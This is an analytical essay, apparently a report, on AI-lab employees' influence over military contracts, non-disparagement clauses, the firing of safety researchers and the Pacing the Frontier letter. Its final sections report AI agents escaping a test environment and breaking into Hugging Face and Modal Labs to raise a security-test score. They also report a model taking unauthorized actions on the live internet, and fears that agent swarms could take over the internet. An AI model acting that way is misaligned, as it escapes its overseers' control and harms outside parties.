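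| | Anthropic's terms (the Pentagon rejected them) | OpenAI, after March 2 | Google, April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance of Americans | Ban on mass surveillance | "Shall not be intentionally used" | "Should not be used" |
| Autonomous weapons | Ban on lethal autonomous warfare | Ban only where law or policy requires human control | "Should not be used" without appropriate oversight |
| Safety filters | No power to intervene once Anthropic has delivered the model | OpenAI controls them | Google must adjust them at the government's request |
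| Can the developer see the use? | No | Partly, through its cloud and cleared staff | Probably not |

The biggest difference between OpenAI's contract and Google's is who controls the filters. In Bullock's reading, Google has to remove any Gemini safeguard that stops the government from doing something lawful. He also told Nolan that OpenAI's contract seemed to include some guarantee against certain kinds of mass surveillance, and that Google's had none. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI policy at Cambridge, called Google's terms "strictly weaker" on the available evidence. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) also described them as more permissive than OpenAI's.

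That evidence is incomplete. OpenAI chose which parts of its contract to publish, and Bullock cautions that other parts may undermine its assurances. Google published nothing, and its wording became public through a leak to The Information. This difference could make OpenAI's contract look better than Google's.

Google defended the deal without confirming that it existed. In a memo to staff on April 28, Kent Walker, now its president of global affairs, wrote that the company had "proudly worked with defense departments since Google's earliest days", according to Value The Markets' *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest*. He also endorsed what he described as a consensus that current AI tools are unsuitable for domestic mass surveillance. Google could also point out that OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar terms, and that the Pentagon's treatment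 of Anthropic had shown the possible consequences of refusing.

Managers also reassured staff that the Pentagon would only get access through an API, an interface for sending requests to a model. Turner thinks this was misleading. The developer usually hosts the model and can scan the requests, but he expects that for classified work Google installs servers inside the military's closed network. His guess is consistent with the isolation such networks require.

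Google's employees had less leverage than OpenAI's. OpenAI announced its deal on the day the government blacklisted Anthropic, when public attention was high. Google signed after two other companies and never announced its deal internally. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that some colleagues didn't know about the letter to Pichai. By the time the letter had about 1,000 signatures, the contract was in force.

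### One employee's campaign

Turner's account of his attempt to stop the contract is the most detailed record of what an employee tried at any of the three companies, but the managers he criticizes might well describe events differently.

Turner's campaign began with immigration enforcement. In January federal agents shot and killed two people, and Turner learned that Google sold cloud services to the agencies involved. He concluded that petitions, sit-ins and even mass resignations wouldn't move the company, because executives had prepared for them. AI teams depend on a few people who are hard to replace, so he thought ten of them, or perhaps one, could do more than a hundred ordinary engineers. He chose Dean, Google's 30th employee and a leader of the Gemini project. Dean had also signed the 2018 pledge against autonomous weapons. Turner believed the pledge already committed Dean to leave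 if Google signed an "all lawful use" deal.

On February 26, Turner posted a message in an internal DeepMind channel urging the industry to stand with Anthropic, and more than 125 people reacted with a heart. He wrote to them privately and, with friends' help, collected about 250 signatures in a day or two on a petition asking Dean to act. He later regretted that the petition demanded protections only for Americans, because this asked for too little before negotiations had started.

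In early March, Turner encouraged Dean to sign the court brief. Dean signed it, breaking publicly with Google's silence. Turner also recruited eight of the brief's eighteen signers from DeepMind. He sent memos to Google's lawyers suggesting that the company file a brief too, since the government could use the same threat against Google in any later negotiation. Microsoft filed one, but Google didn't.

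Turner expected Pichai to offer vague promises, so he gave Dean something specific to ask for, the 25-page draft policy with its review body, which he completed on vacation days. He tried to make it acceptable to the people who would oppose it. Google's cloud division would get two of the seven seats, reviews could delay a contract by ten days at most, and deliberations would stay confidential. He also included provisions he expected to trade away, such as a right to appeal to Alphabet's board. Specialists in military and surveillance law commented on drafts, and one told him it was "actually pretty good".

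On March 17 Turner had lunch with Dean and proposed that Dean lead the review body. Dean didn't take up the idea, and Turner won't discuss the rest of the conversation. On April 1 Turner messaged Hassabis directly. Hassabis referred him to two senior policy staff, who passed him on to more junior colleagues, who seemed enthusiastic but said an answer would take months. Turner pointed out that the Pentagon had given suppliers until July to accept its terms, and offered to fly to London to answer questions. He says the senior staff never replied. At 11:45 p.m. on April 27, he learned from a group chat that Google had signed.

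The absence of a binding provision doesn't show that Dean never threatened to resign, because Pichai may have refused to yield or the Pentagon may have refused the provision. Turner infers that Dean made no such threat, since Turner would have expected it to produce at least one binding provision. Dean left Google in the summer, but Turner, who reported the departure in August, acknowledges that no public information connects it with the contract.

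A campaign that relies on a single person ends if that person declines. Turner still chose to rely on Dean because he thought Google could break up a group of senior people who threatened to leave together. It could offer each of them a large bonus, and none of them would know whether the others meant it. He had arranged for several senior colleagues to support Dean, but only if Dean moved first.

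Few people resigned. When Turner left on June 9, he knew of only one other person who had quit over the deal, René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Android. According to Biddle, Sofia Liguori, the DeepMind engineer who resigned in October, had stopped working the day after news of the contract, using sick leave and holiday. Others at DeepMind put their effort into the union drive.

### Could Google have gotten better terms?

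Turner accepts that the Pentagon would have rejected his draft policy. He argues that Google could then have walked away, and that it might have formed a common front with OpenAI and Anthropic if it had shown some independence earlier. He concedes that Elon Musk's xAI would still have supplied its models.

The Pentagon probably wouldn't have refused all limits, though. On March 2, after Hegseth's January 9 order, OpenAI announced a "shall not" clause on surveillance that the Pentagon had agreed to. Two days later, Michael thought a deal with Anthropic was close. Hegseth said he objected to suppliers having a "veto power" over the military, which a ban on one kind of use arguably doesn't give them. OpenAI had also asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company. Google could at least have asked for OpenAI's surveillance clause. If it did, the Pentagon's answer isn't public.

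Earlier protests affected the negotiations. On March 18 the New York Times reported that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped a military contract in 2018 after employee protests. A former official said the Google signatures on the court brief had added to the concern, and that some in the administration feared Google would back out again. Turner believes he contributed to this hesitation by recruiting signers, which seems plausible given that he had approached Dean.

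The protests may have backfired by leading the Pentagon to seek stricter terms from Google. An official who worries that a supplier's staff will force it to withdraw can avoid the supplier or insist on terms that make withdrawal and interference harder. Google's contract, which came two months after OpenAI's, requires the company to adjust filters and acknowledges that it cannot veto lawful uses. There is no direct evidence that the Pentagon demanded these terms because of Google's history, but a customer worried about withdrawal or interference would have wanted them.

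Google's own review process still had some effect in a narrower case, a Pentagon drone contract that the company reportedly stopped bidding for after an ethics review. Turner credits Google for this but points out that a drone contract describes a particular use, so reviewers can weigh its benefits against its harms and say no. Under the classified deal's "any lawful" terms, the Pentagon doesn't have to tell Google what it is using Gemini for, so reviewers have no specific use to assess.

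## Can AI employees criticize their companies without punishment?

Since 2024, AI employees have won the freedom to criticize their companies, a procedural concession, mostly for people who have already quit. OpenAI released most of its former staff from contracts that forbade criticism, and Google has said it won't enforce similar ones. Current employees have much less protection. Technology companies have repeatedly fired activists and critics, usually citing other reasons. This matters because outsiders often can't judge a company's other promises unless its staff can speak. Leaks exposed Project Maven, Dragonfly and Polaroid's film sales to the passbook office, and the public knows how Google worded its classified Pentagon contract only because somebody leaked it.

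### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI used to pay its staff partly in units that entitled them to a share of the company's profits. The units vested over several years, after which employees would normally keep them even if they left. Under OpenAI's exit papers, however, departing employees had 60 days to sign a general release, which included a lifetime promise not to criticize the company and a ban on revealing that the promise existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the promise, could lose all their vested units. OpenAI could also exclude former staff from the sales it periodically arranged, which were almost the only way to turn the units into cash.

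Many employers offer departing staff extra money for their silence, and those who refuse are no worse off. OpenAI instead threatened to take back pay that people had already earned. Those who had been there longest had the most to lose, and they probably also knew the most.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, refused to sign the agreement. *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, puts the equity he risked at nearly $2 million. He mentioned his refusal on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, and on May 17 the news site Vox published an article about the agreements. Altman replied the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he hadn't known about the provision allowing it. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI this power. He may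 still have been telling the truth about not knowing, since executives sign many documents they haven't read closely.

Within a week of the first article, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed. It released them from their promise not to criticize the company, except where OpenAI had also agreed not to criticize them. It dropped that promise from its standard exit papers, and in June it promised former staff the same chance to sell units as current staff. Former employees still had to keep confidential information secret.

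OpenAI probably gave way so quickly because it gave up almost nothing. It lost no products or customers, and it said it had never used the power. Every current employee would also leave one day, so even those with no interest in AI safety had a personal reason to want the clause gone.

### What the Right to Warn letter asked for

On June 4, 2024, less than two weeks after OpenAI released former staff from their non-disparagement agreements, the thirteen signers of the "Right to Warn" letter published four demands: no clauses against criticism over risks, a verifiably anonymous channel for concerns, a culture of open criticism, and no retaliation against people who disclose confidential risk information as a last resort. The first demand also asked companies not to punish such criticism by withholding vested pay, as OpenAI had threatened to do. The third would let staff raise concerns publicly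 as long as they protected trade secrets.

The signers limited their fourth demand by accepting that, once an adequate anonymous process existed, staff should try it before going public. The word "verifiably" matters in the second demand because a hotline is little use to employees who have to take the company's word that it can't identify them. Six of the thirteen signers withheld their names, according to The Verge.

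Companies have gone furthest in adopting the letter's first demand, on nondisparagement clauses, which was the easiest to meet. OpenAI had met most of it before the letter came out. Anthropic acknowledged in July 2024 that some of its severance agreements had contained nondisparagement clauses, and said it would not enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns. That October, it added a promise to its Responsible Scaling Policy not to use such clauses in ways that would discourage people from publicly raising safety concerns. Google kept its clause for DeepMind's London staff for another two years.

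On the second demand, The Information reported that OpenAI adopted a whistleblower policy after Anthropic took similar steps. Such policies mostly direct concerns to the company's own managers or board, while the signers also wanted a way to raise them with outsiders. Several companies say they already have the open culture described in the third demand. No leading developer appears to have accepted the fourth, which would require a company to promise in advance not to fire someone who publishes its secrets.

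Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the letter, gave OpenAI credit for the first concession but warned that employees might still fear "being fired and sued for damages", the South China Morning Post reported. The release removed a penalty for criticizing OpenAI after leaving, but it did not protect employees who wanted to criticize the company and keep working there.

### DeepMind's lifetime clause

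Some DeepMind employees in London had contracts that forbade them to criticize Google for the rest of their lives. This became widely known in October 2026, when Sofia Liguori, the engineer who had resigned over the company's military contracts, told the BBC about the clause and said she had decided to ignore it. She had always been prepared to lose her job for her activism, but "being sued by Google is different," she told Breese.

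Her colleagues then checked their own contracts and found similar clauses. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that dozens of them joined an internal discussion, where some compared the company to the regime in George Orwell's *1984*. Google has not disclosed how many people signed such a contract. Steinhorn reports that Liguori looked into other leading AI labs and found none with a clause this restrictive.

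Google responded within about two weeks of her resignation. An executive told UK staff that the company doesn't enforce the clause against people who have left. A spokesperson told the Washington Post that Google had recently changed its contracts for new hires so that the ban no longer extends beyond the end of employment, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). Existing contracts did not change, and International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026) reported on November 5 that staff wanted the clause removed from those too.

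The most recent report is more favorable to the staff. On December 1, Steinhorn wrote that the company "is looking to retroactively amend" the older contracts, but there is no report that anyone has received an amended one. At the start of December 2026, new hires had a contract that would let them criticize Google after leaving, while longer-serving staff had an executive's assurance and might later get a better contract.

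An assurance has some legal weight. English courts sometimes prevent a company from going back on a clear promise not to enforce its rights if someone has relied on it, though the company can often withdraw the promise after giving notice. Still, an engineer who joined in 2023 and wants to speak out after leaving would have to count on winning that argument against one of the richest companies in the world. British law also protects some whistleblowers whatever their contracts say, but not every public critic. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* repeats one employee's explanation of why the clause matters even if no court would uphold it: "If it's not enforceable, then the reason is to basically intimidate people."

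These changes don't seem to cover criticism by current DeepMind employees. The new contracts drop only the ban that continues after employment, and the executive's assurance concerns former staff. Google says it has internal channels for reporting safety concerns and has "always encouraged an open dialogue" about them.

Liguori's disclosure seems to have achieved more on this point in two weeks than the petition with more than 600 signatures did on the Pentagon contract. Google, like OpenAI, could concede without giving up any business. It also faced a union vote in the same office within weeks, so management had an extra reason to placate the staff when the bad publicity came.

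### The reasons companies give for firing critics

Amazon's 2020 dismissals come closest to punishment for speech alone. Amazon required employees to get approval before discussing its business in public, and it had warned leaders of the climate campaign that they could lose their jobs for breaking this rule. In January 2020 more than 350 employees deliberately broke it together by publishing criticism under their own names. Amazon did not fire them all, but in April it fired two of the campaign's leaders, Emily Cunningham and Maren Costa, who had by then begun criticizing conditions in its warehouses during the pandemic. It said they had repeatedly violated internal policies, and that the right to criticize working conditions did not exempt employees from those policies. Tim Bray, a vice president, resigned in protest.

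The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the US agency that protects workers' right to organize, found merit in the women's complaint. Amazon settled in September 2021, just before a hearing, and agreed to give them back pay and post notices telling its workers that it can't fire them for organizing. The settlement came 17 months after the dismissals, long after other employees had seen the campaign's leaders lose their jobs.

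US labor law mainly protects employees who act together over their own pay and working conditions. Warehouse safety during a pandemic is clearly a working condition. An engineer who objects to how a customer uses a product has a weaker claim, so the employees in the military disputes were much less able to rely on the same remedy.

Google has more often accused critics of mishandling information. In November 2019 it fired four employees, some of whom had opposed its work for the US border agency. It said they had repeatedly violated its data security policies by searching for and sharing documents outside their own jobs. They replied that the documents were open to the whole company and that Google was punishing them for organizing. A few weeks later it fired Kathryn Spiers, a security engineer who had written a browser notice reminding colleagues of their right to organize. In December 2020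 the NLRB's lawyers accused Google of illegally firing two of the five, including Spiers.

The same month, Google parted with Timnit Gebru, who co-led its Ethical AI team. A manager had demanded that she retract a paper criticizing a kind of AI that powers some of Google's search results. Fortune (2021) reported that Gebru says Google fired her, while Google says it accepted her resignation. In February 2021 Google put the team under a new executive and cut the responsibilities of Samy Bengio, the research manager who had overseen Gebru and the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell. That month it also fired Mitchell, a co-author of the paper, saying she had moved confidential files out of the company. Bengio resigned in April.

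Other dismissals followed protests that disrupted work. In April 2024 employees opposed to Project Nimbus occupied Google offices in New York and California, including the office of the head of its cloud division. The police arrested nine people, and within a week Google had fired about 50. Google said all of them had been directly involved in the disruption, but the organizers said some were bystanders. At Microsoft, protesters interrupted the company's fiftieth anniversary celebration in April 2025 and a speech by Nadella in May, and Microsoft fired employees after both. In August it fired four more over the encampment and the occupation of Smith's office. Smith said the occupiers had hidden phones there as crude listening devices.

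An employer can reasonably refuse to let staff occupy a vice president's office, and firing people for that is weak evidence about whether they could have criticized the contract by email. The dispute over whether Google fired bystanders matters more for free speech. If Google did fire people for standing near a protest, employees will keep away from lawful ones too. Microsoft fired the four protesters in late August and cut services to the Israeli military in September, which suggests that a company can punish protesters and still make concessions. Later activists may conclude that disruption works but gets some people fired.

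Lists of dismissals leave out critics whom companies tolerated. Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI attacked the Pentagon deal on X, and Jeff Dean of Google signed a court brief that embarrassed his employer. There is no sign that either company punished them. People who are hard to replace seem able to say more than others, such as workers at Google's contractors. In February 2025 a union alleged that GlobalLogic, which managed about 1,800 people who rated and labeled data for Google's AI, had banned talk of wages in its online forums and fired a worker for starting conversations about pay (Fortune (2025)).

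### Fewer places to talk

Before 2019, Google's staff could argue about almost anything on internal mailing lists and question executives at a weekly meeting. These channels made the 2018 protests much easier to organize, because someone who wanted signatures could reach thousands of colleagues in an afternoon. In August 2019, Google issued guidelines that discouraged political arguments at work. In November, Pichai cut the meetings to one a month and limited them to products and strategy, complaining of a coordinated effort to share the conversations with outsiders. Google also closed mailing lists, according to a former engineer who spoke to Nolan, so employees lost another place to meet.

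Pichai's complaint was partly fair, because executives can't speak frankly to 100,000 people if reporters receive a transcript the same day. But closures prompted by leaks also encourage more leaks, since employees who can't raise an objection inside the company have more reason to take it to a reporter.

Companies can also restrict what staff say in the channels that remain. Liguori told Breese that a senior manager refused her request to discuss Nimbus in a team meeting. She also said that when she posted news articles about it internally, Google deleted the ones containing the word "genocide" under a rule against aggressive language. In May 2025 Microsoft employees found that their emails didn't arrive if they contained words such as "Gaza" or "Palestine". Microsoft said it was trying to limit mass political emails to people who hadn't asked for them.

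After Google lost a large antitrust case in 2024, it told staff not to discuss the case inside or outside the company, and the Alphabet Workers Union complained to the NLRB. To settle the complaint, Google said it would no longer enforce overly broad limits on talking about how the case might affect people's jobs, according to PYMNTS. Parul Koul, the union's president, called the reversal "encouraging" in a union statement. Staff won the right to talk about their own jobs, which labor law protects, but that does little for someone who wants to talk about a weapons contract.

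### The three safety researchers OpenAI fired

The most disputed dismissals so far took place at OpenAI around the end of September 2026. In July the company had disclosed that several of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. On October 1 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three employees who worked on safety, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it.

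Korbak, Wang and Balesni published their account on October 8 in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Korbak says OpenAI told him, orally and not in writing, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR. He answers that talking to METR was his job, and that the company was still writing the rules for an unprecedented investigation at the time. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable so that people can monitor it. He says he removed sensitive details before sharing documents, checked with his managers, and understood that senior leaders supported the work. Wang says OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email. She says she was given the access for recruiting and had asked the IT staff to end it. When she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she says, she reported it within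 minutes. All three deny leaking material for an article in The Information about a less monitorable design for OpenAI's models. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

OpenAI says it dismissed the three for a "breach of trust". On October 1, it said they had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures. After they published their letter, it said a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026)). It told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, and it did not connect the dismissals to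 METR or to the Hugging Face investigation. Other evidence gives OpenAI's case some support. Its staff handle unreleased models and security flaws that could do real damage in the wrong hands. In July, 394 of its employees and its chief scientist had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, so it did not punish all public dissent. In their letter, the researchers also confirm that Wang opened the email and that Korbak and Balesni shared information with outsiders as part of their work.

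Outsiders don't know what information OpenAI thinks the three mishandled, which policies it thinks they broke, or whether those policies were written down at the time. They also don't know whether board members and executives had approved Balesni's exchanges, as he believed, or who gave The Information its story. The letter mentions a rumor that someone had shared a board-level memo, which the researchers say OpenAI never raised with them. OpenAI may be silent for ordinary reasons, since employers seldom publish details of disciplinary cases, but its silence leaves the researchers without a specific charge to rebut.

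Both accounts could be largely true. OpenAI's safety staff had long consulted outside experts informally, and after the leak the company may have decided to strictly enforce a policy it had applied loosely. In that case, the three broke a rule by doing what everyone around them considered normal. Establishing whether OpenAI singled them out would require comparing their conduct with that of colleagues who shared similar material and kept their jobs, and only OpenAI has those records.

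In an earlier, somewhat similar case, OpenAI fired safety researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He said afterward that he had sent a safety planning document to three outside researchers for comment, after removing anything sensitive, and had also angered managers by giving the board a memo about weak security. OpenAI said that his security concerns had not led to his dismissal. In November 2025, Future of Life Institute (2025), which grades AI companies on safety, noted that nobody had publicly reported a new case of retaliation at OpenAI since the summer. The three dismissals came less than a year later.

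Korbak and colleagues say the dismissals have made their former coworkers afraid to speak. This could happen even if OpenAI's account is accurate, because an employee who can't tell which conduct crossed the line will avoid anything close to it. AI researchers handle confidential material all day, and most have probably sent something they shouldn't have. Loosely worded information rules therefore give a company grounds to dismiss almost anyone, including people it finds troublesome.

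### Why a release is easier to hold a company to than a culture

OpenAI's release of former staff does far better on the five tests than any promise of openness.

| Promise | What it rules out | Who can enforce it | Who can check it | Cost of withdrawing it | Did conduct change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's release of former staff, 2024 | Penalties for criticism, except under mutual agreements | Each person released | Each person released | High, since each of them would have to agree | Yes |
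| Google's new DeepMind contracts, 2026 | A ban on criticism after leaving | Each new hire | Each new hire | Low for future hires, high for those who have signed | Yes, for new hires |
| Google's assurance about older contracts, 2026 | Enforcing the clause against people who have left | Possibly a court | Former staff, if Google sues them | Bad press and some legal risk | Google says it didn't enforce the clause anyway |
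| A culture of open criticism | No particular act | Nobody | Staff, in part | Low | Disputed |

A release is complete when the letter arrives. The company gives up a right it held against a named person, who can show the letter to a judge. If OpenAI sued Kokotajlo for criticizing it, he wouldn't have to prove anything about the company's motives.

A company's culture depends on managers' decisions about whom to promote, invite to meetings and dismiss. To show that a company broke a promise of openness, an employee has to prove why managers made one of those decisions, and the company controls most of the evidence. Most US employers can also dismiss staff for any reason the law doesn't forbid. A company can withdraw a promise of openness without announcing it, so staff may not find out until someone loses a job.

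However, the release is strong because it covers so little. It doesn't let anyone reveal confidential information, and it helps only former employees, whose knowledge quickly becomes outdated in such a fast-changing field. Current employees know about the next model and the next contract, but they can rely only on the company's culture for protection.

Staff can avoid some of this by asking for rules about particular situations. Korbak and colleagues want OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organizations. A hypothetical rule might let staff send an approved evaluator anything on a published list without asking. For other material, a named officer would have to answer within two working days, and no answer would count as permission. OpenAI could still fire someone who followed the rule, but it could no longer claim that the person had broken a policy on sharing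 information. Colleagues could check the list themselves, for example to see whether it covered Korbak's messages to METR.

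## Have employees changed how AI labs handle dangerous models?

AI employees have changed how their companies talk about dangerous models more than how the companies handle them. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training, tightened their monitoring of AI agents and let in outside evaluators. Break-ins by the companies' own agents that summer explain most of these changes better than the staff letter that appeared around the same time. OpenAI employees did win a big change within days in 2023, but they were demanding the return of their chief executive.

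### Two episodes at OpenAI

On November 17, 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Within three days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, unless the board resigned and reinstated him. Microsoft had offered them all jobs. Altman returned within five days of his dismissal, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

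Hardly any company could survive losing nine-tenths of its staff in a week, so the employees had enormous leverage. Many also had money at stake, because the crisis put a planned sale of employee shares in doubt. The directors had explained the dismissal so poorly that staff could sincerely believe the board was wrecking the company. An OpenAI executive told employees that the dismissal had nothing to do with safety practices, so the revolt wasn't a rejection of caution. But the board was the only body that could overrule OpenAI's executives on safety grounds, and the staff had shown that it couldn't remove the chief executive without their consent.

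The other episode began that July, when OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. The company promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had "secured to date", to be used over four years. Fortune later reported that the team never received it and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power. In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and OpenAI dissolved the team.

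The promise was smaller than it sounded. For example, a hypothetical company that starts with 100 units of computing power and doubles its supply every year has 800 units in the fourth year. If its safety team gets 20 units every year, it receives about 5 percent of the company's computing power over the four years. If the team gets 20 units in total, or five a year, it receives a little over 1 percent.

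Better wording would have had a limited effect, because the team's leaders could appeal only to the executives who had made the promise. Their resignations embarrassed OpenAI, but the company also lost the people who would have used the computing power. Leike went to Anthropic, and in July 2026 his name was near the top of the signatures on *Pacing the Frontier*.

### What the signers of *Pacing the Frontier* asked for

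The letter's signers wrote that leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research, and that AI's capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They argued that society may need a way to gain time, but that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing down.

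The signatories did not yet ask anyone to slow down, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* on the day of publication. This let people with very different views sign. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said he didn't know whether slowing down would ever be necessary, but that failing to plan for it would be negligent.

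A July 28 copy of the *Pacing the Frontier* list has 1,134 signers, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic accounted for 533, OpenAI for 330, Google for 191 and Meta for 62. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the AI newsletter writer Mowshowitz, cites another count from that evening that used LinkedIn to roughly estimate the number of employees at each company. It put the share who had signed at 9.8 percent for Anthropic, 3.3 percent for OpenAI and 1.9 percent for Google and DeepMind. Mowshowitz noted that Elon Musk's xAI was conspicuously missing.

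The signers included many of the people who run these companies. Dario Amodei and four other Anthropic co-founders signed, including Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark. So did OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, and its chief scientist, along with Meta's chief scientist and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter within hours. Altman told reporters the next day that OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

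It's therefore doubtful that the letter counts as employee pressure. A petition normally comes with some threat to management, and this one had none. The companies could agree with it and give up almost nothing, since it named no model, threshold or date and required nothing of any employer.

### Why the signers wrote to the government

The signers gave competition as their reason. If one lab slows down alone, its rivals will still build the most dangerous models a little later, so employees can't solve the problem by petitioning their own managers. Staff at Google and OpenAI had run into the same problem in February over the Pentagon contracts.

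Antitrust law is another obstacle, because competitors that agree to hold back their products risk breaking it. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI researcher who signed, mentioned this problem, and Amodei has written that some useful kinds of coordination would need government support because they are "legally challenging". Only governments can negotiate with China.

Writing to the government also made signing easier, because nobody had to oppose their employer. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that thinks advanced AI is likely to destroy humanity, called the letter "softpedaling". He objected that readers could take a phrase like "emerging risks" to mean today's security failures when a signer meant human extinction. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was deliberately ambiguous, but thought a blunter letter would have lost many of the most senior signers.

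I think Mowshowitz is right about the trade, though the breadth had a price.

Executives could endorse the letter without changing anything at their own companies. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines and the letter's first listed signer, recognized this. He valued the letter for making it widely known that people across the industry were worried, but he wanted the labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

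The government's first moves did little for the signers, because none of them gives anyone a way to slow AI development. A week after the letter, the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others about how it would vet new models before release. It had no plans to publish the evaluation framework, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). In September it produced an Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. It also took steps toward an incident hotline with China.

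### The letter or the break-ins?

On July 21, a week before the letter, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Its agents had also hacked into another company, Modal Labs, and did both to get a better score on a security test. Anthropic disclosed three incidents later that month, including one in which a contractor's test environment had internet access by mistake. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, separately reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during a test.

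Both companies then paused some of their reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward. OpenAI's pause lasted two weeks. Anthropic stopped its higher-risk training environments for several weeks and suspended outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Most of Anthropic's training had resumed by September 1, but some risky environments were still paused pending a manual review or better monitoring.

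Some people in the industry credited the letter. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Roon, an OpenAI researcher who signed it under that pseudonym, wrote "Pacing the frontier success story?" But Roon also hoped that next time the labs would act before "any absurd loss of control events", which concedes that the break-ins came first.

The timing also suggests that the break-ins, rather than the letter, led to the pauses. The letter came out on July 28. Mowshowitz was already discussing a partial pause the next day, and by July 30 Altman had said that the Hugging Face incident forced OpenAI to pause training. The letter can hardly have caused a pause that quickly. Anthropic's explanation also fits the break-ins better, since it said the pauses gave it time to deploy real-time monitoring and harden its test environments. The signers hadn't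 asked for these measures, which are repairs after a security failure.

Employees at Google and Meta also signed the letter, but by early September only OpenAI and Anthropic had revealed pauses, and both had just disclosed break-ins. This comparison is weak because OpenAI and Anthropic also had the highest shares of signers. Still, it seems unlikely that 3 percent of OpenAI's staff, making no threat, could have stopped a training run that their managers wanted to continue.

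The break-ins probably also increased the number of signatures. Nolan writes that they prompted the letter, although the idea was older. Korbak and colleagues credit the term "pacing" to Jasmine Wang, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed that fall. In early June, Anthropic had already said the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" AI development, while OpenAI argued that democratic governments must set the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

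The pauses do poorly on the five tests. Each company decided alone what to stop and when to restart. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards nonprofit, called them a good first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions. The monitoring that followed may last longer than the pauses. OpenAI's new tools are meant to alert its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of worrying activity, and to pause the model automatically if nobody resolves the alert in that time.

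### What the letter may have changed

The letter more plausibly influenced what company leaders said in September. In its post on the incidents, Anthropic mentioned that senior leaders and many employees had signed the letter, and promised to say more about how it would contribute. About two weeks later, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly. He took the essay's title and goal from the letter.

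He gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was that he feared a repeat of the Hugging Face incident with more capable agents. Within six to twelve months, he thought, a swarm of them might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. He did not cite staff opinion as a reason.

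Amodei proposed that companies give outside evaluators lasting, "employee-like" access, that companies in democracies coordinate on safety standards and speed limits, and that governments then seek a global agreement. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for its rivals. Altman responded on September 12 with a similar pledge for OpenAI, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

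Even if a competitor's promise moved Altman, employees may have influenced him indirectly through the job market. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He says those companies almost always became much more interested in the practice afterward. Employees use this leverage before they are hired, so it does not appear in petitions. However, the evidence comes from an executive praising his own company's strategy. Mowshowitz also worries that candidates may name a practice to show they would fit in at Anthropic, which would lead rivals to overestimate how much recruits care about it.

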